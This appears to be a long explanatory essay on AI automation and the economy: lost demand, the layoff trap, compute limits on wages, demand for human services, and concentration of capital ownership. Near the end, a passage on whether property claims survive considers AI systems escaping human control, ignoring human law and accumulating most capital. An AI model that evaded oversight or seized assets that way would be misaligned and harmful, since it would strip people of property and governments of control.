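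Government transfers work even at an interest rate of zero. In the example, the government could borrow 9.5 from the owners, who are saving more anyway, and pay it to workers, who would spend 9 of it. If it taxed the owners instead, it would need to move the full 20, because each dollar would raise workers' spending by 95 cents but cut owners' spending by 50 cents. Borrowing is easier at first, but if the shift in income is permanent, public debt grows by almost a tenth of national income every year.

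The memo's scenario depends on Congress not passing transfers. Congress is still arguing in mid-2028, with unemployment above 10%. Citadel Securities expects democracies to act sooner. The pandemic supports that view, since by Citrini's own account the US government ran deficits of 15% then, easily more than it would need in this scenario.

The owners could also spend more than half of their income. Cowen expects rapid progress in AI to create things worth buying, and Imas notes that earlier generations never imagined air conditioning or video games. Fornaro and Wolf are less optimistic, because the very rich save more of each dollar as they get richer. The EPI talk uses a standard estimate that one more dollar of share wealth raises spending by about 2 cents. US households' shares would have to rise from $40 trillion to about $180 trillion to fill a gap of 9% of GDP that way. In the memo,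 share prices fall instead. By the same estimate, a 38% fall would cut spending by another 1% of GDP.

None of these alone would reliably fill a gap of 9, but several together could, as long as the central bank and the government respond while the gap is opening.

### What the data of 2026 can settle

Much of the Citadel Securities reply is about how fast AI will spread. New technologies have usually spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the easy uses run out. Survey data showed little growth in daily use of AI at work. Replacing most office workers would also take far more computing power, and rising demand would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. This last limit is real, but it loosens whenever a new model does the same work with less computing.

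Citadel Securities also cited data from early 2026 showing unemployment at 4.28% and 11% more job postings for software engineers than a year earlier. By June, however, young workers in occupations exposed to AI had fallen further behind, so more postings for engineers evidently did not mean that young people were starting office careers.

Total spending, however, has held up well. Output was still growing fast in the third quarter of 2026, when pay fell to a record low share of income. This counts against the idea that a falling labour share must quickly reduce demand, but it doesn't refute the memo, in which output also grows fast until late 2026 and the recession comes in 2027. The clearest difference so far is that Citrini imagined waves of layoffs from early 2026, while the Burning Glass researchers found that firms were mostly hiring less. Slower hiring gives households, banks and governments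 more time to adjust than layoffs would.

The critics also appeal to history. Citadel Securities points out that steam power, electricity and computers all raised output and real incomes. According to the EPI talk, US productivity growth sped up by about 1.5 percentage points a year in the mid-to-late 1990s, and those were good years for workers. In an optimistic Goldman Sachs forecast, AI speeds up productivity growth by about the same amount. This history is good evidence about an AI boom like that of the 1990s, but much weaker evidence about a change as fast as the one in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

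### Engels' pause

British industrialisation is a closer historical test, because output per head rose in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated. Friedrich Engels noticed this at the time, and the economic historian Robert Allen later named it "Engels' pause". An analyst raised it in the debate about the memo (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*).

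The pause counts against the claim that spending must collapse, although some have used it to support Citrini. Output per head could not have kept rising for decades without buyers, so other spending must have grown enough to make up for stagnant wages. The pause does support a gloomier view of household income. Workers waited decades for their share of the gains, and a lack of customers did not force employers to pay them more.

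Allen believes that a new pause began in the United States and Britain in the early 1970s. By Citrini's figures, labour's share of US output fell by 8 percentage points between 1974 and 2024, and the economy kept growing. But in both cases the shift was much slower than the memo's 10 points in four years, and firms still needed most people's work. They show that demand can survive a slow shift of income towards owners, but not whether it could survive a sudden one.

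### The AI Layoff Trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that firms don't hold back from layoffs, even when every firm can see that they will cost it customers, because each firm keeps everything it saves by automating but bears only a small part of the lost demand.

Suppose seven identical firms compete in an industry. A worker costs $100, and AI can do the same work for $30. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their pay elsewhere, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Replacing one worker then saves the firm $70. The worker has $70 less to spend, so the industry loses $35 in sales. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the one that replaced the worker loses only $5 in sales.

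Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Say that the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. Each firm then automates until this cost reaches $65, which is 65% of its tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35%. In general, the two shares are

$$\alpha_{\text{alone}} = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k} \qquad \alpha_{\text{together}} = \frac{s - \ell}{k}$$

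where $s$ is the saving per task, $\ell$ the lost sales per task, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ the extra cost of the hardest task. The more firms there are, the less of the loss each one bears, so the excess is largest in industries with many small competitors. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and automate no more than was good for its profits.

The firms themselves would be better off with less automation. At 65% automation, each firm earns $1.60 more for every job it started with than if nobody had automated, but at 35% that gain would be $6.10.

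The firms still can't solve this by agreement. If all seven promised to stop automating at 35%, any one of them could earn another $4.50 per job by secretly going on to 65%, whatever the others did. Rivals can't easily check how much work a firm has automated. An agreement among only four firms would achieve less, because they would still ignore the other three's losses and would stop at 50%. Workers can't solve the problem by bargaining with their own employer either, since most of the lost sales are other firms' sales.

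Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes other firms. In this example the tax would be $30, and each firm would choose to stop at 35%. A universal basic income would not change what firms do, because it would add the same amount to their sales however much they automated. A tax on profits would not change what they do either, because the choice that earns the most before a proportional tax also earns the most after it. Wage insurance and retraining would help, since displaced workers who recover more of their pay keep spending more.

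### How far the trap depends on its assumptions

The model has no central bank and no government that reacts to layoffs. A basic income fails in the model because the payment is fixed. If policy raised total spending by $35 every time a layoff reduced it by $35, automation would no longer hurt other firms' sales, and this argument for the tax would no longer hold. Fornaro and Wolf describe the same conflict between what is good for one firm and what is good for all firms, but they recommend interest rate cuts together with employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. Like the automation tax, an employment subsidy makes workers cheaper relative to machines, but it also raises workers' incomes.

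The model also covers only one industry, so it leaves out what happens to money that isn't spent there. That includes the $30 that goes to the AI supplier and, in the basic version, all of the owners' profits. This makes sense for restaurants, whose owners may spend their money on something else. In the economy as a whole, somebody receives that money and may spend or invest it, so the loss per layoff could be much smaller than $35. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry also reduce sales in others. Both effects are real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

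Output in the basic model never falls, either, because each firm makes the same amount however much it automates. Weaker demand only lowers the price, and the lower price makes up for part of the dollar losses to workers and owners. So the model gives a good reason to expect too much automation and disappointing profits, but it doesn't show that the economy would produce less.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that mass layoffs together with falling profits would be a sign of the trap. Neither had appeared in the US economy as a whole by late 2026. They acknowledge that displacement may never become fast enough for the effect to show.

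### How long a shortage could last

Output would shrink and stay low only if several things went wrong at once. Imas works through a case in which labour's share of income falls from 60% to 5%, workers spend 90% of their income, owners spend 20%, and nobody invests the rest. Output falls by almost half. But Imas thinks this is very unlikely, because it requires almost total automation, owners who want nothing beyond what they already have, and governments that do nothing for years. People would probably also keep some jobs that depend on physical presence or personal trust.

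Imas also describes a slower way for the economy to shrink, through too little saving. It comes from *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young people save for retirement out of their wages, and their savings pay for the next generation's machines and buildings. When software lowers wages, they save less and the stock of capital shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. With a higher saving rate, the same technology makes people permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond, for example by saving through a public investment fund.

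Lost demand is therefore a danger, but policy can counter it, so it doesn't permanently limit an automated economy. The economy can still produce the goods, and the government only has to get money to people who will spend it. These policies may have to continue long after the transition, however. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the interest rate that keeps everyone employed stays lower for as long as owners receive the larger share. The risk is greatest in the first few years, when incomes could fall faster than legislatures act and households still have debts they took on while earning their old salaries.

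Even if a data-centre boom closed the whole gap in the example, workers would still have 40 instead of 60.

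## What human work would still pay: Restrepo's model and Imas's argument

If AI went on to do everything employers now pay people to do, workers might not keep even those 40. Their earnings would then depend on how cheaply machines could replace them and how much buyers cared that a person had done the work.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models wages in a fully automated economy. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, assumes that people have learned to do every kind of work with compute, the processing power on which AI runs. That is the paper's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). It covers physical work, since computers can control machines, and even therapy. An AI therapist might lack the human touch but make up for it by being available at any hour and never getting tired, though it might need so much compute that nobody would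 use one.

### Bottleneck tasks

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output would stop growing, or the work's price would rise without limit, once people and machines stopped doing more of it. Growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science are probably bottlenecks. Other work is supplementary, which means the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Restrepo's candidates for supplementary work include crafts, hospitality, design, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

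Suppose firms used AI for everything except deliveries. Each year computers would produce more goods, and the same number of drivers would have to deliver them. The price of a delivery would keep rising until firms found it profitable to use some compute for driving. The same happens with every other bottleneck, so firms end up using compute for all of them. From then on, output grows as fast as compute does. People may still do some of this work alongside the machines, but growth no longer depends on them. Restrepo writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working, but in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

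### The compute ceiling on wages

Once a computer can do a job, no firm has a reason to pay a person more than the compute would cost. Suppose it takes 3 units of compute to replace a waiter for an hour, and each unit adds $5 to output wherever firms use it. Hiring the waiter frees 3 units, so the waiter's hour is worth $15. Wages for people who compete with machines settle at the value of the compute that would replace them. People whose work firms don't automate earn less than that, because otherwise firms would buy the compute.

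If firms use compute in every kind of work, total output is

$$Y = A\,(Q + H)$$

where $Q$ is all the compute in the economy, $H$ is the compute it would take to replace everyone who works, and $A$ is what one unit adds to output. Workers together earn $A \times H$, so their share of income is $H/(Q+H)$. Say that $H$ is 100 and $A$ starts at 1:

| | Output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
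| 100 units of compute | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 9,900 units of compute | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 9,900 units, and software that needs half the compute | 19,900 | 100 | 0.5% |

Workers earn the same in the second row as in the first, but the economy is 50 times larger and they receive a hundredth of it. In the third row, better software halves the compute needed for every kind of work. Replacing a person then takes half as much compute, but each unit of compute does twice as much, so the wage stays the same and the labour share halves.

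Workers do worse when software improves only in their line of work. If translation suddenly takes half as much compute and nothing else changes, the value of a unit of compute barely rises. Translators' pay then falls by nearly half, unless they can switch to work that is still expensive to automate. Everybody else gains a little from cheaper translation.

In Restrepo's model, wages rise with technology if AI also does scientific research, because better technology makes both workers and compute more productive. Output rises faster than wages because the amount of compute is also growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero whether or not AI does research.

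This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs $10^{15}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together managed about $10^{21}$ in 2023. That equals between a thousand and a million brains, in a world of more than eight billion people. So even if AGI software arrived tomorrow, compute might be scarce at first and human work might stay valuable. But nobody knows whether replacing a worker takes as much compute as a brain uses, and it might take far less. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute can keep growing as it has, because chip makers are approaching the scale of single atoms. Slower growth in compute would keep labour's share up for longer.

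### Why comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a unit of compute can draft ten contracts or, with a robot, serve two tables, while a person can draft one contract or serve one table. A person who serves a table frees half an hour of compute, enough for five contracts, but one who drafts a contract frees only six minutes. So it makes sense to hire people as waiters, even though the robot serves tables twice as fast.

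But if an hour of compute costs $4, the waiter can't earn more than $2, which doesn't cover the rent. So an economy could fail the household income condition even if everyone who wants work can find it.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, discuss the case where the value of people's work falls below their cost of living. People can't survive on such a wage without government support, so they end up unemployed. Something similar happened to horses. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, points out that there are far fewer horses now than when they were the best means of transport, because most would now cost more to keep than their work is worth.

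Firms might not hire the waiter even at $2. Patel, who interviewed Imas and Trammell together in 2026, suggested that firms will organise production around AI systems that work thousands of times faster than people. Fitting a person into that process could cost more than the person saves. Trammell agreed, since one slow or unreliable step can spoil the whole product.

### When wages fall

More reassuringly, workers as a group also earn at least as much after AGI as before it in Restrepo's model. If they earned less, some of them could earn more by setting up a zone without AI and producing there as they used to.

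However, "before" means an economy with no compute. People earn high wages today partly because they have plenty of machines to work with, and an AI-free zone would need those machines too. Thompson and colleagues think workers would be much less certain to gain if the economy moved from today's partial automation to full automation.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show how wages can rise a long way and then lose the whole gain. In their model, as in Kording and Marinescu's, automation crowds people into the work that is left. It also spreads the existing machines over more tasks. People earn more than machines only while there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. With ten units of capital for every unit of labour, that holds until machines can do ten elevenths (about 91%) of all tasks. In one example, wages climb until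 machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before machines can do 91%. After full automation, people earn what they would have earned if machines could do nothing.

More capital can postpone the fall, so the outcome depends on a race between automation and investment. In the long run of Korinek and Suh's simulations, capital grows by 18% a year. Suppose there are always some tasks left that only people can do:

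- If machines take over less than 9% of the remaining tasks each year, faster automation makes wages grow faster.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows them down.
- Above 18%, wages collapse and stay low.

These percentages depend on how productive machines are and how much people save, so they are not forecasts. Capital has never grown by 18% a year for long in a rich country. With slower investment, slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse.

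If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people save. When full automation takes 20 years in the simulations, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. When it takes five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first, but by about the ninth year there is enough capital to make labour scarce again, and they recover. This last case looks most like an economy in which AI does nearly all office work and robots lag behind, and nine years is a long time for a family to wait. (It is also a much harsher path than the scenarios to 2030 of Korinek and colleagues, in which average wages rise.)

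In Restrepo's model, how suddenly wages fall depends on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job only once they can spare the compute, and people move out of it gradually. If compute is plentiful but the software doesn't work yet, firms automate the job as soon as it does. Workers with no other task to move to then suddenly lose the extra pay their scarce skill earned them.

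### Competition for land and energy

In the argument so far, only compute and people have been scarce. But data centres and factories also need land, energy and minerals, and so do people.

Suppose a family earns $2,000 a month and spends $800 of it on rent and energy and $1,200 on everything else. AI halves the price of everything else, and competition from data centres and their owners doubles the price of land and energy. The family now needs $1,600 plus $600, or $2,200, to live as it did before. Its wage is still $2,000, so it is poorer even though most things it buys have become cheaper.

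Korinek and Stiglitz expect that, in the long run, the gains from automation will go to the owners of resources that people and machines can't make more of. If a growing population of highly productive AI systems competed for these resources, ordinary people might not be able to afford enough to live on.

Korinek and Suh tested a milder version by adding a fixed resource, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income. They used their least dramatic scenario, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wages in that scenario would otherwise rise forever, but with the fixed resource they peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital.

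Restrepo acknowledges the problem but thinks it has limits, because AI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Even if it didn't, total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would be at least as high as before AGI. That is good for people who own land, but a tenant could face both a lower wage and a higher rent.

### Jobs that machines might not take over

All this assumes that compute can replace people everywhere. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model (2025)* drops that assumption for physical work. If there is at least one essential physical task that machines can't do at any price, people keep a place in production however much compute there is. If compute stops growing at some point, people also keep a place when machines can do the task but automating it is very expensive.

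*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues for a different bottleneck, which is checking AI's work. If firms deploy more AI agents than people can supervise, some of the output will only look useful, and errors will build up in the economy's machines and software. Firms would then need people to decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. Whether this protects wages depends on whether AI can reliably check AI. If it can, firms could buy compute to do the checking, as they could for other tasks.

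Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where fans pay to see human effort that no amount of compute could replace. They add that the economy could still grow, because growth doesn't require more and more sport. Korinek and Suh likewise allow for "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, that society could reserve for people. Enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. It is unclear how much of this work people would want to buy.

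### Imas's argument about human services

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects people to want a lot of human work. Imas begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

Suppose a household spends $80 on goods and $20 on services from people. AI cuts the price of goods by three quarters, so the same goods now cost $20 and the household has $60 left over. If it spends $20 of that on more goods and $40 on restaurants, tutors and massages, the share of its spending that goes to services from people rises from 20% to 60%. Imas calls these services the relational sector, which includes nursing, teaching, childcare, hospitality and art. Customers value them partly because a person provides them.

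Something like this happened to farming. About 40% of American workers had farm jobs in 1900, and less than 2% do now. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

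Rich households already spend more on services of this kind. In 2022, the top fifth of US households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. These figures don't measure how much households were paying specifically to have a person provide the service, since a family may pay for a good school mainly because nothing else teaches as well.

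Imas and colleagues have tried to measure the preference directly:

- In experiments with Kristóf Madarász, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, picked at random, couldn't have it. The participants were anonymous, so they weren't showing off.
- With Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21% to the value of one made with AI.

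In the interview with Patel, Imas said that producing many copies of the AI print made "no difference" to its value, which doesn't match the 21% in the essay. Both versions support the idea that people see AI products as easy to copy. But the experiments are about exclusivity, which matters much less for a nurse than for a print. They don't show that patients would pay extra for a human nurse if a robot were just as good.

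Imas also notes that education, care, hospitality and similar sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the US. That figure includes people whose jobs have nothing to do with human contact, and people employed only because machines can't yet replace them. Imas thinks labour's share of income may well fall, but not to zero. In the interview, Imas called for much better data, such as surveys of how much more people would pay to keep a person in a particular task.

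### Who would pay for the services

The household in the example still had its $100. If its members had lost their jobs, they might have had nothing left to spend on massages, even with cheap goods. Imas recognises a version of this problem for developing countries. Many of them depend on making commodities for rich countries, and they may not have the incomes to support a relational sector of their own.

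Patel raised a related objection, that the human part of the economy might keep shrinking. People who earn their living from human services spend part of their income on machine-made goods. That money goes to the owners of the machines, and only some of it comes back to human services.

Suppose service workers spend 30% of their income on other people's services, and the owners of machines spend 10% of theirs. Out of a total income of 100, workers then receive 12.5 and owners 87.5, because 30% of 12.5 plus 10% of 87.5 is 12.5. If the owners also spent 30%, workers would receive 30. If the owners spent 1%, workers would receive about 1.4. So the leak that Patel describes keeps the workers' share low, but that share shrinks over time only if people, and owners above all, spend less and less of their income on human services.

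### Trammell's reply: machines will make new things to want

Trammell, who heads economics at the research group Epoch, first shows how strong Imas's case could be. Suppose a person's satisfaction from $K$ machine-made goods and $L$ human services is

$$u = N\,(1 - e^{-K/N}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Machine-made goods can never provide more than $N$ units of satisfaction, however many there are, and human services can never provide more than 1. With $N = 10$, human services matter much less, but people eventually have so many goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, and they spend nearly everything on services. If inventors keep finding new products, though, $N$ rises too. The table shows labour's share of spending in both cases, with the amount of human services fixed at 1.

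| Machine-made goods ($K$) | No new products ($N$ stays at 10) | New products ($N$ rises with $K$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

Trammell thinks the right-hand column is closer to what will happen. An economist in Mongolia a thousand years ago might have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and they still spend almost nothing on singers. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of GDP.

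Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison. A doctor might leave every task to AI except explaining the diagnosis and supporting the patient, and if patients paid more for that, the doctor's job would belong to the relational sector. Imas also looks at what billionaires buy today, such as handmade clothes and food picked and prepared by hand. In a comment on the essay, Trammell objects that this shows only what rich people choose from the products of their own time. We would learn little about a modern American's budget by studying a rich person in medieval England, who had no modern products to buy.

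History supports Imas in one respect, because two centuries of automation moved workers into services and left most people employed. But those services grew while no machine could do them, so we can't tell from this how many people would keep choosing a human teacher or nurse once a machine was just as capable. In the interview, Imas accepted that labour's share would go to zero if new machine-made products appeared fast enough and human services did not expand in the same way. Trammell called the continued neglect of singers a central prediction that "could go either way".

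People could also spend their money on other scarce things. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts and cleared flight paths for private jets, as well as weapons and lawyers, which people and governments buy to have more than their rivals. None of these things needs much human work once AI can do lawyers' work.

### Time, taste and the number of jobs

Human services also take up the customer's time. If every adult worked 30 hours a week serving one person at a time, adults would have to spend an average of 30 hours a week as customers. Work done without the customer present allows more hours of work for each hour of the customer's time, since a musician can spend years writing what an audience hears in one evening. Large audiences have the opposite effect, because one singer can perform for thousands of people at once.

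Trammell expects customers to become less willing to spend time on services performed by people. Many people already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver, and some would choose it even if the ride with a driver were free. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an evening at an ordinary concert means giving up something better. Wages could then fall to zero for all but a few exceptional performers, even if people still liked human performances. In the simpler case where machines only add to what people can buy, Trammell thinks wages would probably rise.

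Relational jobs might also be hard to get. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* suggests that they would go to people with the right relationships. That would be a serious problem for anyone whose only asset was a professional skill that AI had made cheap.

Tastes may change too. People who grow up with AI therapists may not miss human ones. Imas suggested in the interview that evolution works against such a change, because people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But evolution takes many generations, so we can't use it to predict much about what people will buy in the next fifty years.

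A faster kind of selection may work in the other direction. Trammell argues that rich people who never tire of accumulating capital will save more than those who spend their money on human company, and will eventually own most of the wealth. Total spending will then reflect their tastes. Imas answers that industrialists have usually ended up spending their fortunes, often to win admiration, for example by building libraries. Patel replies that they did so because they were going to die. Trammell adds that heirs and foundations have broken up large fortunes in the past, and that this may stop if the owners live much longer.

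## Trammell and Patel: who would own the machines

If people who never stop accumulating wealth end up with most of it, most of the income in a fully automated economy would go to very few people. Trammell and Patel made this case at length in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in December 2025. They start from the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty, who they think was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

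### Piketty's claim and the usual objection

In *Capital in the Twenty-first Century* (2013), Piketty argued that wealth gaps tend to widen from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute or something like a war destroys the largest fortunes. The rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest US university endowments earned the highest returns, which Piketty attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

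Most economists objected that capital accumulation limits itself as long as labour and capital are gross complements. In the earlier example, when owners doubled their machines, their income fell and wages rose. So a rich family that saves more can overtake other rich families, but the rich as a group don't get further ahead of workers.

Trammell and Patel agree that this objection holds for the past. If machines had been able to replace workers easily for centuries, as Piketty believed, investment alone could have kept economies growing, and each new invention could have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, growth in the richest countries has been roughly steady.

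Full automation would remove the objection. Once robots can build, run and repair other robots, a new machine no longer needs a worker to be useful, so its return falls much less as more machines are built. Owners could then keep reinvesting at good returns, and little of the gain would go to wages.

### Two families over thirty years

Suppose two families each own $100,000 of shares, earn 10% a year on them and have no other income. One saves 80% of the return and the other saves 20%, so their wealth grows by 8% and 2% a year.

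| | Saves 80% | Saves 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth at the start | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly spending at the start | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Wealth after 30 years | $1,006,000 | $181,000 |
| Yearly spending after 30 years | $20,100 | $14,500 |

The thrifty family ends up about 5.6 times as rich as the other. If it had started out richer, that gap would have grown by the same factor, which is

$$\left(\frac{1 + s_1 r_1}{1 + s_2 r_2}\right)^{30} = \left(\frac{1.08}{1.02}\right)^{30} \approx 5.6$$

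where $r$ is a family's return and $s$ is the share of it that the family saves.

Wages dampen the effect. If each family also earned $60,000 a year from work and spent all of it, the thrifty family's income after 30 years would be only about twice the other's. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which would strengthen the effect. At a 30% return, the gap would grow about 110-fold in the same 30 years.

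The table also shows that a gap in wealth isn't the same as a gap in living standards. The thrifty family spends less than the other for about 24 years, so some of its later wealth is a reward for going without. But this is a weak defence of very large fortunes, because a family with $1 billion could save 80% of a 10% return and still spend $20 million a year.

### Better returns for large investors

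Rich families may also earn more on each dollar they invest. Young companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by 2025. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of assets that outsiders find hard to value, such as unpublished technology. Large funds can pay experts to investigate these assets, which small savers can't afford to do.

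If the thrifty family in the example earned 12% instead of 10%, it would end up 8.6 times as rich as the other. But the argument about returns is less certain than the one about saving, because AI could make private companies easier to value or make it cheaper to pool small savings into large funds.

The kind of assets people own also matters. The poorer half of Americans hold about 50% of their wealth in real estate, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce chips or robots. The price of the median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value isn't in land that robot factories might one day need.

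Trammell and Patel estimate that if all kinds of wealth gained equally from automation, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75. Because company shares would gain most, they suggest it would rise to perhaps 0.95, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

### Whether capital's share would keep rising

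Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital's share of income would reach 100%. People add a machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year because better hardware replaces it, and savers want 3% for waiting, a $100 machine has to earn more than $33 a year, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level, and capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

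Obsolescence may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since old hardware loses value because the same money now buys better hardware. Albrecht acknowledges that fast progress has opposing effects, and nobody knows which would be stronger.

But extreme inequality doesn't require a capital share of 100%. If a tiny group owned all the capital and everybody earned the same wage, the Gini coefficient would roughly equal capital's share of income. At a share of 75%, it would be about 0.75, well above South Africa's record. Albrecht's objection does matter for workers, who would keep a quarter of a much larger total income.

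### Heirs who spend or divide the money

Family fortunes have often ended because somebody spent them or split them among many children. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a blog post about an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of a tycoon with four children who each have four children, so each grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune.

Whether dividing fortunes among heirs evens out wealth depends on the rate of return. Suppose each generation lasts 30 years, and each parent has four children and saves 80% of the returns. At a 5% return, the fortune grows 3.2 times before it is divided by four, so each child gets about a fifth less than the parent had. At 10%, it grows tenfold, and each child gets two and a half times what the parent had. Dividing fortunes therefore did more to even out wealth when returns were low than it would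 under full automation. Some rich families would also have only one child, or leave everything to one heir.

Some families would still spend down their fortunes. But Trammell and Patel expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital, and longer lives would make inheritance rarer. The families who didn't overspend would then own a growing share of all wealth.

Bad investments can ruin a family too. Suppose an investment gains 80% or loses 50% each year, with equal chances. It returns 15% a year on average, but somebody who puts everything into it loses 10% over one good year and one bad one, because $1.8 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. Somebody who puts in half their money each year and holds the rest in cash gains 5%, because $1.4 \times 0.75 = 1.05$. The Kelly rule is a formula for how much to risk to get the best long-run growth. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone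 saved at the same rate and had the same opportunities, people who roughly followed this rule would almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. So individual fortunes would keep disappearing, but wealth would still become more concentrated.

### New bottlenecks and new owners

The companies that lead in AI today may not own what is scarce later. Astral Codex Ten recalls that the computing revolution didn't enrich IBM as people might have expected, and that the internet didn't do much for Yahoo. Trammell and Patel make a similar point about railways, where most of the gains went to people who traded the goods trains carried. If chips became plentiful, the income could move to whoever owned energy, land or some machine that doesn't exist yet.

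This is a good reason to doubt that today's AI shareholders will own the future economy, but a much weaker reason to expect equality. Rich investors can diversify, and they can sell shares in chip makers to buy power stations. A family without savings benefits from a new bottleneck only if it already has the thing that is scarce. The most likely candidate is human work, if Imas is right about how much of it people will want to buy.

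### Whether property claims would survive

All of this assumes that people who own shares today could still collect on them after AI transforms the economy. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* finds it odd to imagine that AI this powerful would still be under human control and subject to 2025 property law. *On Owning Galaxies* says the belief that AI shares will one day buy galaxies comes from "a huge lack of imagination".

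There are some reasons property might survive. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems own property, so that they would have something to lose if the legal system broke down. An AI that took people's assets would then risk losing its own to other AIs. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* adds that AI companies train their systems to follow company specifications, so even an AI that worked as intended would not necessarily redistribute anything.

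But Assadi's proposal could make the compounding worse for people, because an AI system that owned assets and spent almost nothing would build up wealth even faster than the thrifty family. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicts that humans' share of capital will fall to roughly zero, because AI systems will know much better than people which new kinds of capital to buy. People could still grow richer in dollars, as the second family did, as long as the AI systems respected their property.

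The argument's assumption that property rights will survive is therefore a real weakness, but that shouldn't reassure anyone. If AI systems ignored human law, people would lose their shares and governments would lose the power to tax. If a democratic government rewrote property law instead, the result could be much more equal.

### Poverty is a separate question

Stratechery also objects that a world in which AI can do everything sounds wonderful for everyone, because robots could supply every material want. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* similarly argues that if a few owners end up with whole galaxies, even small gifts from them would make everyone else very rich.

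Growth alone wouldn't keep everyone out of poverty. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. If their wages disappeared, a tenfold rise in share prices would give them nothing, and they would still need money to buy even cheap goods. But if the economy had grown a lot, a fairly small transfer could keep them out of poverty.

Suppose average income is ten times today's and the Gini coefficient is 0.95. Government takes 5% of all income and divides it equally. Everybody then receives half of today's average income, which would end most poverty unless rents and energy prices had soared. Yet the Gini coefficient falls only to 0.90, because a flat tax shared out equally reduces it by the same percentage as the tax rate. To bring it back to today's 0.42, the tax would have to take 56% of all income. (Both figures assume that the tax doesn't shrink the economy.)

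Trammell and Patel show that inequality would be extreme if full automation arrived, people kept their property and nobody redistributed much. They don't show that people would be poor, which would also require wages to fall below the cost of living and people without capital to receive too little from governments or donors.

Inequality could still matter in a world without poverty, even apart from its political effects, because some things would stay scarce. In *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a critic of one optimistic scenario points out that people in rich countries still die for lack of medicine or a home, although they are far richer than their ancestors. The critic expects a milder version of this to continue.

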